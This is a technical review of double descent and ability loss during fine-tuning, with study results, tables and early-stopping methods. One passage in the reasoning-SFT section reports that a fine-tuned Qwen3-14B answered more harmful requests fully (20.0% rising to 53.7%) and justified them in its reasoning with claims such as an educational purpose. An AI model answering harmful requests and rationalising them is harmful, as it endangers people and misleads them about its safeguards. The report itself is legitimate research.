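On both tasks, accuracy peaks at epoch 6, dips at epoch 8 and recovers by epoch 10. The HumanEval dip is four problems out of 164. The GPQA percentages correspond to 148 test questions, so that dip is three questions. The standard error of each accuracy is between 3.5 and 4 percentage points. These changes are too small to count as a dip and recovery, and Ruan and colleagues also attribute the HumanEval fluctuations to the small test set.

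The perplexity curves don't qualify either, because neither falls again after it starts rising. GPQA perplexity falls slightly and then rises until training ends, and HumanEval perplexity rises throughout.

A fine-tuned model's accuracy can hold steady on the original queries while falling on slightly altered ones. Ruan and colleagues compared checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10 on GSM8K, with and without a harmless opening sentence added to each query. Without the added sentence, accuracy rose slightly, from 75.6% at epoch 3 to 76.4% at epoch 10. With it, average accuracy over four different openings fell from 74.1% to 72.4%.

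O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same separation between validation loss and task performance on four commercial tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples per task, in separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. In every combination of model, task and method, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose up to eight, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. Meanwhile, task scores from an automated judge held steady or improved.

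Their training examples had passed the same judge, so a model that imitates them closely may score well regardless of its loss. The filtering also left few wrong labels. Stephenson and Lee saw no double descent below about 2.5% label noise in image classifiers trained from scratch, so clean data alone could explain why the judge's score didn't dip.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether the learning-rate schedule affects the result by training one Qwen3-8B model for eight epochs at a constant rate. Its validation loss ended at 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the decaying schedule. Removing the decay did not make the loss recover by epoch eight in that run, though it could still recover after many more epochs.

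### Repeating a small set of reasoning examples

Repeating training examples can raise accuracy substantially, which may look like late generalisation. In their main experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned three models on long worked solutions and conversations from a general-purpose dataset. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200, so runs with more epochs used fewer distinct examples. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and GPQA.

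| Epochs × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

For Olmo3-7B, accuracy rises and then stays level while the loss on held-out examples keeps climbing, so neither measure dips and recovers. For the two Qwen models, accuracy peaks and then declines, with an especially large drop for Qwen3-4B, but it is still falling in the longest runs. These models had already fitted their training examples almost perfectly by 32 epochs, so fitting the training set was not enough to start a recovery.

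Each row of the table is a separate run on a different amount of data, so the table doesn't show what would happen in one continuous run. The falling accuracy of the Qwen models could come from too many epochs, too few examples, or both. Another of their experiments allows a fairer comparison because it keeps the examples fixed. Olmo3-7B, trained on 1,600 mathematical solutions from Qwen3-8B, reached 22.1% accuracy with 4 epochs and 35.5% with 16. Repetition helped there, but two runs aren't enough to show whether accuracy dipped in between.

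Much of the improvement also seems to have come from repetition teaching the model to finish its solutions, rather than to reason better. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B often kept writing until it ran out of space, without giving an answer. On GPQA it finished only 31% of its attempts, compared with 99% after 16 epochs on the smaller set. Of the finished attempts, 43% were correct after one epoch and 41% after 16. The attempts finished after one epoch may have been on easier questions, so this doesn't prove that the model's reasoning stayed the same. In the noisy image classifiers, by contrast, the second rise came from classifying more images correctly.

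Training on wrong answers did not cause a dip either. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B only on solutions whose final answers were wrong. Its GPQA accuracy was 4.5% when trained for one epoch, 11.9% for 4 and 29.3% for 16, each slightly higher than when it was trained on correct solutions. A long solution with a wrong answer may still contain many useful steps, so it is a much weaker kind of label noise than a photograph of a frog labelled "truck".

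### The "double descent" reported for LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has *p* rows and *d* columns, then B has *p* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *d* columns. The number *r* is the rank. A higher rank gives the correction more trainable parameters and, up to a limit, lets it represent more changes to W.

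*LoRA-MGPO* (Chang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses "double descent" for a temporary rise in training loss that appears as the rank increases. An earlier version, *LoRA-GGPO* (2025), describes a test loss that rises, falls and rises again when LLaMA-3.2-3B is fine-tuned at rank 8. This is the reverse of epoch-wise double descent and includes only one descent.

In epoch-wise double descent, the training loss keeps falling while test error rises. A rise in training loss is a different problem, in which the optimiser temporarily fails to reduce the loss, often because its steps are too large. O'Neill and colleagues saw this kind of instability in LoRA runs with a high constant learning rate, where validation loss ended 1.7 to 5.0 above its best value. On a validation curve alone, a brief failure could look like a dip and recovery, so checking the training loss as well helps tell them apart.

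A true double descent can occur over LoRA rank, but this is a pattern across separate models, not within one model's training. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, fine-tuned a small vision transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with 20% label noise. Test loss after 40 epochs was 1.57 at rank 1, rose to 2.10 at rank 64 and fell to 1.95 at rank 768. Ma also saw a second descent over rank in Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to classify news articles, also with 20% label noise. Ma calls the rise in training loss reported by Chang and colleagues "a different object".

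When Ma trained for 80 epochs instead of 40, the peak moved from rank 64 to rank 32. Nakkiran and colleagues' complexity hypothesis predicts this shift, because longer training lets a lower-rank model fit the noisy labels. The hypothesis also implies that models well beyond the peak should improve with further training, but Ma found that test loss at high ranks got worse when training increased from 80 epochs to 160.

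This result counts against the hypothesis but isn't decisive. The hypothesis concerns classification error, and loss can rise just because a model grows more confident in its mistakes. Ma's runs also used decaying learning rates, and the longest had only about 12,600 updates, whereas the second descent in Iwase and colleagues' pretrained ResNet18 began after about 16,000.

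## Do abilities lost early in fine-tuning return with longer training?

Lost abilities sometimes return. When researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter language model on long mathematical solutions, its scores on coding, science and instruction following fell sharply within the first epoch, then recovered and ended higher than they started. The recovery was smaller or absent with weaker models or poorer training data. In other studies, performance outside the training task rose early, then fell and did not recover.

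### How losing an ability differs from overfitting

Overfitting lowers a model's scores on new examples of its training task. A model can also lose prior abilities during fine-tuning, which lowers its scores on other tasks. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on a card game, then tested them on new hands and under a changed rule. Test loss on new hands kept falling, so the models were not overfitting, but accuracy under the changed rule got worse.

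A model can also lose an ability that it gained earlier in the same run. It might first learn a general skill that works on related tasks, then a narrower version that works only on data like its training set. Testing the model before fine-tuning helps to distinguish this from the loss of a prior ability, because an ability gained during the run appears as an early rise above the initial score.

The curves look alike because in every case a test score falls while the training loss improves. The score can fall even when the ability is intact, if the model starts reaching its output limit before it answers. Olmo3-7B often did this after one epoch in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments. In such cases, the score would recover as soon as the model learned to finish within the limit.

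### The dip and recovery in reasoning models

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports the clearest recovery. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The main experiments used Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. The training set had 20,480 math problems, each with a long solution written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers kept only solutions whose final answer passed an automatic check.

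Training ran for eight epochs in batches of 256, or 80 updates per epoch and 640 in total. The learning rate rose steadily to 0.00005 over the first 64 updates and then decayed on a cosine schedule. The table gives averages over three random seeds. All scores are percentages except those for AlpacaEval, where a separate model rates each response.

| Benchmark | Start | Update 10 | Update 20 | Update 80 (1 epoch) | Update 640 (8 epochs) |
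|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8 | 79.3 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 14.7 | 13.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 37.5 | 38.0 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.8 | 42.1 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8 | 61.1 | 40.8 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 64.2 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |
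| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 0.53 | 0.68 | −1.94 | 0.53 | 1.49 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 54.7 | 55.2 | 50.2 | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| TruthfulQA (helpful answers) | 94.4 | 95.4 | 49.8 | 81.4 | 96.0 |

Scores on every benchmark except AIME24 hit a clear low at update 20. The coding score fell 22 percentage points, and the share of helpful answers on TruthfulQA fell by almost half. All nine scores finished above the starting model's, by 21.6 points on GPQA but only 1.6 on TruthfulQA. Most had passed their starting values by the end of the first epoch, but instruction following and TruthfulQA took about four.

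The curves fall from their starting point and then rise, with no real early peak. At update 10, the largest gain on any percentage score was 1.5 points, and the learning rate had reached only about a sixth of its maximum, so the model had hardly changed.

This dip also cannot come from memorising repeated examples, because by update 20 the model had trained on 5,120 solutions, a quarter of the training set, only once each. Its cause is therefore different from that of the dip in image classifiers that memorise wrong labels.

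The model's ability to avoid giving harmful answers did not return. Of 300 harmful requests, it answered 20.0% with fully harmful content before fine-tuning and 53.7% after eight epochs. Its reasoning often included a justification for the harmful answer, such as an educational purpose.

### Why the scores fell and came back

The researchers think this happens because long solutions are hard to learn from. The model first copies their surface features, mainly their length, and only later learns useful steps such as checking a result or going back to fix a mistake. If they are right, people who test a model after a short run can mistake unfinished training for a permanent loss of ability.

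Response lengths support this. On GPQA, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens before fine-tuning to 23,300 at update 20, then shrank to 9,000 by the end. On MMLU-Pro, it reached 27,300 at update 20. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many responses probably reached it before giving an answer.

The speed of the recovery also suggests that the model had kept most of its knowledge. Between updates 20 and 40, its MMLU-Pro score rose from 40.8% to 69.5%. The model is unlikely to have forgotten that much general knowledge and then relearned it from about 5,000 mathematical solutions.

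In another experiment, the researchers removed the long reasoning from each training example and kept the short final solution. At the checkpoints they measured, coding scores never fell below 35.9% and instruction-following scores never fell below 61.6%. They did not measure update 20 in that run, so they could have missed a brief dip, but responses stayed short throughout.

Response length can't fully explain the dips, though. Between updates 20 and 40, coding accuracy recovered from 15.5% to 38.6% while coding responses grew from 14,700 tokens to 21,400. AIME24 scores also rose while responses grew to 25,300 tokens. Reporting how many responses finished, and how accurate the finished ones were, would show how much of each dip came from responses being cut off at the length limit.

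The dip also appeared on the tasks closest to the training data. The MATH500 score fell by almost ten points during training on mathematics. When the researchers trained the same model on long coding solutions, its coding score fell from 37.5% to 16.2% at update 40, then rose to 66.9% by the end. This suggests that the dip isn't simply a loss of abilities that the training data neglect.

### Which models and data recover

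The same mathematical training set gave very different results on other models. The table shows the starting score, the lowest score and the score after eight epochs. The Qwen3-14B row averages three seeds, and the others are single runs.

| Model | Coding | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 37.5 → 15.5 → 54.5 | 64.2 → 35.6 → 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1 → 22.7 → 31.0 | 54.8 → 42.1 → 56.6 |
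| Qwen3-4B | 20.6 → 14.5 → 24.4 | 49.2 → 33.0 → 47.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.1 → 4.1 → 7.0 | 35.0 → 29.5 → 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.4 → 2.2 → 7.7 | 37.0 → 26.4 → 31.3 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 17.6 → 4.1 → 26.0 | 51.1 → 33.9 → 46.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 7.8 → 0.2 → 43.8 | 55.2 → 26.5 → 42.3 |

Coding recovered fully in every model except the two smallest, but instruction following finished below its starting value in five of the seven models. Training on mathematics gives a model little practice at following unusual instructions, so this decline may be closer to a true loss of ability.

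The researchers conclude that a model needs enough prior ability to learn the useful steps in long solutions. They add that ability is not the same as size. For example, InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but started with much lower scores. Their claim that the 1.7-billion-parameter model had marginal or negative gains on every benchmark is too strong, because its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%. But its GPQA score fell from 14.3% to 6.2% and recovered only to 9.4%.

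Poor solutions can prevent a recovery even in a strong model. The researchers kept the same problems but replaced the long solutions with short, human-written ones that often skipped steps. Qwen3-14B's coding score fell from 37.5% to 6.5% and recovered only to 20.4%. Qwen3-8B's fell from 29.1% to 7.7% and stayed there.

Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on different numbers of long solutions. They found that a small set lengthened responses and lowered mathematical accuracy, but that accuracy recovered with a larger set, especially in larger models.

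### Early gains that fade

In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that test performance peaked early and did not recover in models that reason about DNA, RNA and proteins. They connected small Qwen3 language models to existing biological models through newly trained layers. In the DNA task, the model reads a normal sequence, a variant of it and a description of the molecular pathway, then identifies the resulting disease. The out-of-domain test used pathway networks absent from the training set.

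The 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on familiar networks rose from about 0.68 after one epoch to about 0.90 by epoch 16. Its accuracy on unfamiliar networks peaked near 0.73 at two to four epochs and fell to about 0.68 by epoch 32. The 4-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. On an RNA task, where the model picks a drug target for a disease, the larger model's accuracy on an unfamiliar disease peaked at about four epochs and then drifted down.

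A drop of 0.05 is modest, but Fesser and colleagues averaged three seeds for DNA and RNA, and protein models showed the same early peak in a single seed. The layers that feed in the biological data were untrained when fine-tuning began, so these models probably lost an ability they had gained during fine-tuning rather than one they already had.

The card game gives a similar result. The model sees four playing cards and must combine their numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-domain test. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy on this test peaked at 17.52% and fell to 8.97% by the end of fine-tuning. Qwen-2.5-7B's fell from 19.67% to about 17.1%.

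The test has only 234 hands, so the drops amount to about 20 fewer correct hands for Llama and about six for Qwen. A drop of six could easily be noise, particularly as the comparison starts from the best checkpoint of the run. A later sweep of a Qwen model shows how noisy the scores are. Accuracy fell from 19.67% to 11.97% at checkpoint 900, rose to 17.95% at checkpoint 1,300 and fell back to 12.82% by checkpoint 1,600. The apparent recovery at checkpoint 1,300 was a gain of only 14 hands.

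The loss under the changed rule began to rise before accuracy peaked. Jin and colleagues found two opposing changes in the responses. The models increasingly wrote 10 for every face card, which made the whole solution wrong and raised the loss. But when they converted the cards correctly, they were more likely to find a valid formula, so accuracy kept rising for a while. Accuracy later fell partly because the models became less likely to apply a rule that contradicts the training data.

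On two other tasks, navigation and matrix calculations, Qwen's out-of-domain performance peaked late in training, at checkpoint 95 of 100 and checkpoint 650 of 800.

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B on reasoning examples from Open-R1, a public project to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The starting model had the best out-of-domain scores, so there was no early peak. The instruction-following score fell at every checkpoint they list, from 54.16% to 39.37% at checkpoint 2,400. The MMLU-Pro score fell from 52.86% to 42.86%, but the MMLU-Pro scores are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests the test had only 70 questions.

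Reinforcement learning restored some of the lost performance in both lines of work, although more training to imitate the same examples had not. It rewards a model for correct final answers instead of training it to imitate solutions. With reinforcement learning, Llama's accuracy under the changed card rule rose from 8.97% to 15.38%, still below its early peak. In Fesser and colleagues' DNA models, out-of-domain accuracy rose by about 0.05 during reinforcement learning.

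### Does a smaller learning rate prevent the loss?

Over long runs, a smaller learning rate protects abilities that have come back. The researchers behind *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* trained Qwen3-14B for 16 epochs at different rates, with one run per setting:

| Highest learning rate and schedule | Coding after 16 epochs | Instruction following after 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001, held constant | 30.9% | 49.5% |
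| 0.00005, held constant | 54.7% | 60.9% |
| 0.00005, decaying | 58.0% | 65.6% |

At the highest learning rate, the coding score fell from 37.5% to 16.7% at update 20, rose to 51.3% by the fourth epoch, and then fell below its starting value as training continued. Halving the learning rate prevented most of the second drop.

In short runs, a smaller learning rate had the opposite effect. After one epoch, instruction following was 40.5% with a maximum rate of 0.00001, compared with 54.3% with a maximum of 0.00005. After two epochs at the smaller rate, it was still only 41.6%. This is probably because the model was still in the dip when training ended. After one epoch, its responses on the instruction-following test still averaged about 25,000 tokens, much like those of the default run at its lowest point.

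It is less clear whether a smaller learning rate makes the first dip shallower. In the 16-epoch runs with a maximum rate of 0.00005, the rate took twice as long to build up, so at each early update it was half as high as in the default eight-epoch run. Coding never fell below 35.4% in these runs, although instruction following still dropped to about 40%. But the researchers measured only updates 20 and 40 in this period. The sum of the learning rates over all steps took until about update 28 to match the default run's total at update 20, so a short dip in coding could have fallen between the two measurements. Dubost and colleagues had the same problem with image classifiers.

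### What could explain the conflicting results

Model strength explains part of the conflict. Jin and colleagues saw no recovery of instruction following in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In the study that reports recovery, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size also finished well below its starting score, despite eight epochs of training on verified solutions. The biological models were also small, at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The studies' results for models of this size agree more than their conclusions suggest.

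Data quality can have a large effect, as it did with the poor human-written solutions, but it is a weaker explanation for the card game, where the training answers are correct formulas. However, those answers are short and contain little general reasoning that could help with another task.

Too few epochs can't explain why the biological models failed to recover, because they trained for up to 32 epochs on small sets of about 1,000 examples for DNA and RNA. Repeating the same examples may have hurt them. When Fesser and colleagues trained protein models for a single epoch and increased the training set from 4,000 to 20,000 examples, out-of-domain performance rose and then levelled off instead of falling. But repetition isn't always harmful. Qwen3-14B scored 59.9% on GPQA after eight epochs on 2,500 mathematical solutions, compared with 46.8% after one epoch on 20,000, with 640 updates in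 each case.

The card-game models may have trained too little. Their learning rate was 0.000001, a fiftieth of the rate in the main mathematical run. If each of Llama's 1,100 checkpoints is one update, its learning rates summed over all updates come to about 0.00055. Qwen3-14B passed that total around update 38, when its instruction following was still far below its starting value. This comparison is rough because the models and batch sizes differ.

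Even so, more training on the card game would probably not restore accuracy under the changed rule. Every training example with a face card teaches the model to count it as 10, which is wrong in the test. Long mathematical solutions, by contrast, include steps such as checking and backtracking that also help with coding and science. An ability seems more likely to return when the training data exercise skills it depends on. To test this, researchers could train one model on the card game with the face-card rule stated differently in each example, and compare its curve with that of a model trained on the fixed rule at the same learning rate.

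## Does it change when training should stop?

Double descent changes the best stopping point only in runs whose second rise goes above the early peak. In those runs, a rule that stops training after a few epochs without improvement keeps the worse model. In other runs, the early peak is the best place to stop. The validation curve looks the same in both cases when the rule ends training, so the rule can't distinguish them. Combining checkpoints from different stages of training can give a better model than any single checkpoint.

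### How a patience rule works

A patience rule ends training after *k* epochs in a row without a new best validation score, and the researcher keeps the best checkpoint. In Apicella and colleagues' version, a tie does not count as an improvement. If *k* is as large as the maximum number of epochs, training always runs to the end and the rule only determines which checkpoint to keep.

Consider two invented runs with a patience of 20 and a limit of 1,000 epochs. In both, validation accuracy peaks at 80% at epoch 12 and drops to 73% by epoch 40. In run A, it passes 80% again at epoch 500 and reaches 84% at epoch 900. In run B, the second rise also peaks at epoch 900, but only at 78%.

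| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch at which the rule ends training | 32 | 32 |
| Accuracy of the checkpoint it keeps | 80% | 80% |
| Best accuracy over all 1,000 epochs | 84% | 80% |
| Extra epochs needed to finish the run | 968 | 968 |
| Accuracy gained from them | 4 points | None |

The full run takes about 31 times as much training as the stopped one. At one minute per epoch, that is nearly 17 hours instead of 32 minutes. In run A, the extra training produces a better model. In run B, the best checkpoint is still the one from epoch 12, so stopping was right. As long as the researcher saves the best checkpoint, training longer doesn't make the chosen model worse on the validation set, but it can waste a lot of computing time.

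The patience needed for run A depends on when accuracy first passes its early peak, not on when it is highest. Accuracy passes the epoch 12 peak 488 epochs later, so a patience of 488 is just enough. The same setting would keep run B training until epoch 500, adding 468 epochs with no gain.

In Stephenson and Lee's image classifiers, simple stopping rules failed only at intermediate noise levels, where training resembles run A. Adjusting the layers' step sizes, as in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, can also improve the model that early stopping selects.

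### Which score to watch

The choice of validation score affects both when training ends and which checkpoint the researcher keeps. Apicella and colleagues measured these effects separately. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They completed every run, then worked out where a patience of 20 would have ended it. Their measure of what a selection method loses is

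gap = (best test score in the full run − test score of the kept checkpoint) / best test score in the full run

If the best test accuracy was 80% and the kept checkpoint has 76%, the gap is 5% of the best accuracy. The table gives the 95th percentile of these gaps, so about one run in twenty had a larger gap than the one shown. All the networks in the table were trained with cross-entropy loss. Macro-F1 is a score that gives every class equal weight.

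| Data and target score | Full run, chosen by loss | Full run, chosen by target score | Patience of 20, using loss | Patience of 20, using target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, accuracy | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Images, accuracy | 18.3% | 1.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% |

On the tabular data, the target score was the best guide for choosing among all the checkpoints but the worst for deciding when to stop training. One likely reason is that accuracy changes in steps. The smallest dataset has 1,000 examples, which leaves about 135 for validation, so accuracy can't change by less than about 0.7 percentage points. A network that is improving slowly can easily go 20 epochs without such a change, while its loss keeps falling.

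On the images, choosing the checkpoint by loss gave the same large gap with or without early stopping. That choice was probably the problem, because loss can start to rise while accuracy is still improving. No score was best in every setting. Apicella and colleagues suggest studying rules that use one score to end training and another to choose the checkpoint.

This study was not about double descent, and a large gap doesn't imply a second rise. A slow, steady improvement or a long plateau would also cause early stopping with a patience of 20 to end a 20,000-epoch run too soon. The gaps are somewhat inflated because the best test score is the highest of thousands of noisy measurements.

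### When the held-out labels are wrong too

People who train on noisy labels often have no clean validation set. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, showed that a noisy one usually works almost as well. If each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, then

noisy error = clean error × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η

where *c* is the number of classes and η is the share of wrong labels. With ten classes, the multiplier is positive as long as η is below 90%, so the checkpoint with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error. This assumes a validation set large enough to measure the error precisely. The difference between checkpoints does shrink. Run A's four-point advantage would appear as 3.8 points with 5% noise and 2.2 points with 40%, which makes a second rise harder to detect.

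Toner and Storkey proved that no other kind of label noise gives this guarantee for every dataset and set of models. When 42% of labels were wrong and the mistakes always swapped particular pairs of classes, choosing the depth of a decision tree by noisy accuracy lowered clean accuracy by 18 percentage points. Neural networks did much better. Across ten noisy datasets and six loss functions, early stopping with noisy labels matched or beat early stopping with clean labels in 93% of settings, allowing for variation between runs, and beat training to the end in 75%.

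The 93% figure is weak evidence about double descent, because both methods used a patience of 10 and would have missed a late second rise. The comparison with full training is more informative. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, where some mistakes are more likely than others, the final network was more accurate than the early-stopped one under all six losses, by 0.2 to 9.9 percentage points. Using a clean validation set didn't prevent these differences. The runs lasted only 100 to 150 epochs. Accuracy may have dipped and recovered, or improved too slowly for a patience of 10.

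Toner and Storkey warn that with double descent, the second peak in test accuracy can be higher than the first when label noise is about 5%, and they recommend a suitably large patience in that case. They base this on earlier work, including Stephenson and Lee's, so it is not independent evidence. The advice is still useful, because a dataset with 5% wrong labels may seem clean enough for the usual short patience.

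### Combining saved models

An early checkpoint can still be right about test images that the final network has forgotten. Stern and colleagues use this in a method they call Knowledge Fusion:

1. Train the network to the end and save checkpoints along the way.
2. On a validation set, find the epoch with the highest forget fraction.
3. Average the class probabilities from that epoch's checkpoint and its two neighbours.
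4. Mix this average with the final network's probabilities. Try weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one with the best validation accuracy.
5. Treat the mixture as the new predictor, find the epoch that best corrects its mistakes, and repeat until accuracy stops improving.

Suppose the final network classifies a photograph of a frog as "frog" with probability 0.40 and "truck" with probability 0.60, while the early checkpoints give 0.90 and 0.10. If the early checkpoints have a weight of 0.3, the mixture's probability for "frog" is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.55, so the prediction is correct again.

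The mixture is slow to use because several checkpoints have to process every image. Stern and colleagues therefore used distillation, training a new network of the original size to imitate the mixture's probabilities. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet18. The baseline is already an early-stopped network, whose checkpoint they chose using the validation set.

| Training data | Early-stopped network | Combined checkpoints | Distilled network |
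|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, original labels | 78.9% | 79.4% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% random wrong labels | 65.2% | 72.7% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric noise | 50.0% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-100, human labels, about 40% wrong | 54.5% | 63.0% | 64.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, original labels | 65.3% | 68.3% | 70.0% |

The gains from combining checkpoints are large with noisy labels and modest with clean ones. On ImageNet, they ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points across four architectures. Combining checkpoints also helped with fine-tuning. A ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet improved from 80.7% to 81.6% on CIFAR-100 when all its layers were trainable, and from 61.7% to 65.2% when only the final layers were.

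Not all of this comes from recovering forgotten examples, since averaging several models usually helps. With 20% random wrong labels, the same number of evenly spaced checkpoints reached 72.8%, as good as the selected ones. With 40% asymmetric noise they reached only 59.9%, so the selection mattered more there. The main experiments also used half of the clean test set for validation, which people with noisy data may not have. Stern and colleagues report that validating on a held-out part of the training set worked just as well.

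With this method, the researcher no longer has to choose between the two peaks. It doesn't save training time, because the run has to continue past the early peak and distillation adds a second run.

### Averaging before choosing when to stop

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, combined checkpoints more simply, by averaging their parameters:

averaged parameters at epoch *t* = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_t) / t

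Here θ_i stands for the network's parameters after epoch *i*. Updating this average after every epoch takes little compute, so a patience rule can track the averaged model's validation score instead of the latest checkpoint's. The averaged model's score fluctuates much less, which makes the rule more reliable.

This can change the best stopping point considerably. Ranjan and colleagues trained ResNet18 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators. In the noisiest version, about 40% of the labels were wrong. The single network's test error was lowest at about epoch 5 and then went through a double descent. Between epochs 5 and 50, the single network got worse while the averaged one improved. Stopping at the single network's best epoch gave the averaged model a test error of 46.1%, compared with 44.1% when they chose the epoch by the averaged model's own score. With about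 17% wrong labels, the figures were 27.1% and 24.8%. With the original labels, the choice made no difference. (The errors are high partly because the test labels contain human mistakes too.)

Even when stopping at the early peak is right for a single network, it can be wrong for an average of that network's checkpoints. Ranjan and colleagues found that predictions for wrongly labelled training images changed from one epoch to the next about twice as often as predictions for correctly labelled images. Averaging probably cancels much of what the network learned from the wrong labels while keeping what it learned from the correct labels.

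Averaging several independently trained networks also flattened the hump. There were exceptions. On one dataset of online discussion networks, test error showed double descent when both kinds of averaging were combined, but not when single networks were used.

Ranjan and colleagues also recommend temperature scaling, which divides a network's class scores by a constant chosen on the validation set. It leaves the predicted class unchanged but reduces overconfidence. In their experiments, it aligned the loss and error curves, so it mattered less which of the two was used.

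### Does this matter in practice?

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, a 2025 position paper, argues that double descent rarely causes problems in real applications. Early stopping and other regularisation usually remove it, and it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. The paper still considers double descent worth studying as a way to test general theories of deep learning.

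Only part of this argument about model size applies to training time. Early stopping can remove a peak in test error across model sizes because each network is evaluated at its best epoch. Within a single run, it only ends training before test performance can recover. Early-stopped runs therefore can't show whether performance would have risen again with more training.

The point about regularisation applies better here, since strong weight decay or frozen layers can prevent the dip in test performance, although ordinary weight decay may not. The evidence from large language models hardly applies, because a model that sees each text once can't show a pattern over epochs. Ranjan and colleagues note that repeated passes over the data have degraded these models badly enough to limit the practice.

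Pezeshki and colleagues argue, by contrast, that early stopping might keep models from performing as well as they could. The position paper accepts that grokking similarly suggests stopping early may prevent a model from finding a better solution, but adds that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have failed.

In *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting*, Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues (2023) tested longer training on nine public datasets, on subjects such as electricity use, exchange rates and influenza. The transformers they studied were usually trained for at most 10 epochs with a patience of 3. The team allowed 1,000 epochs and, in most runs, also set the patience to 1,000. FEDformer, the strongest of their three models, improved on about 62.5% of the benchmarks, by 6% on average, and got about 3% worse on the others. On the influenza data, its squared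 error fell by 10 to 19%.

Some of the validation curves showed a clear double descent. For example, the Autoformer model's validation loss on exchange rates rose from below 1 to above 2 by about epoch 100, then fell below its first minimum. On the test data, its squared error improved for the shortest and longest forecasts but doubled from 0.51 to 1.08 for forecasts 336 steps ahead. The validation and test data probably cover different periods, so a late minimum in validation loss may not appear in test loss.

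Double descent may not explain all of the improvement, because Assandri and colleagues also changed the learning rate, holding it constant after epoch 5 instead of shrinking it every epoch. Some models may also have kept improving after epoch 10 without first getting worse. The experiment does show that the usual stopping rule often ended training too early for these models, although finding this out meant training for up to 100 times as many epochs. Longer training didn't always help, and one model was still overfitting the traffic data at epoch 1,000.

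The pattern also occurs in data without deliberately added errors. Ranjan and colleagues saw it in the test error of networks classifying land use from satellite images, and in BERT fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews. The BERT result is particularly relevant to fine-tuning, where long runs are rare. These cases weaken the claim that double descent is only a laboratory effect, but they don't show how often the second rise in performance produces a better model than the first peak.

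For a dataset that people will train on many times, one long run with saved checkpoints is a reasonable way to find out whether accuracy gets back above its early peak. If it does, the run shows how much patience later runs with similar settings need. Otherwise, they can use a short patience.
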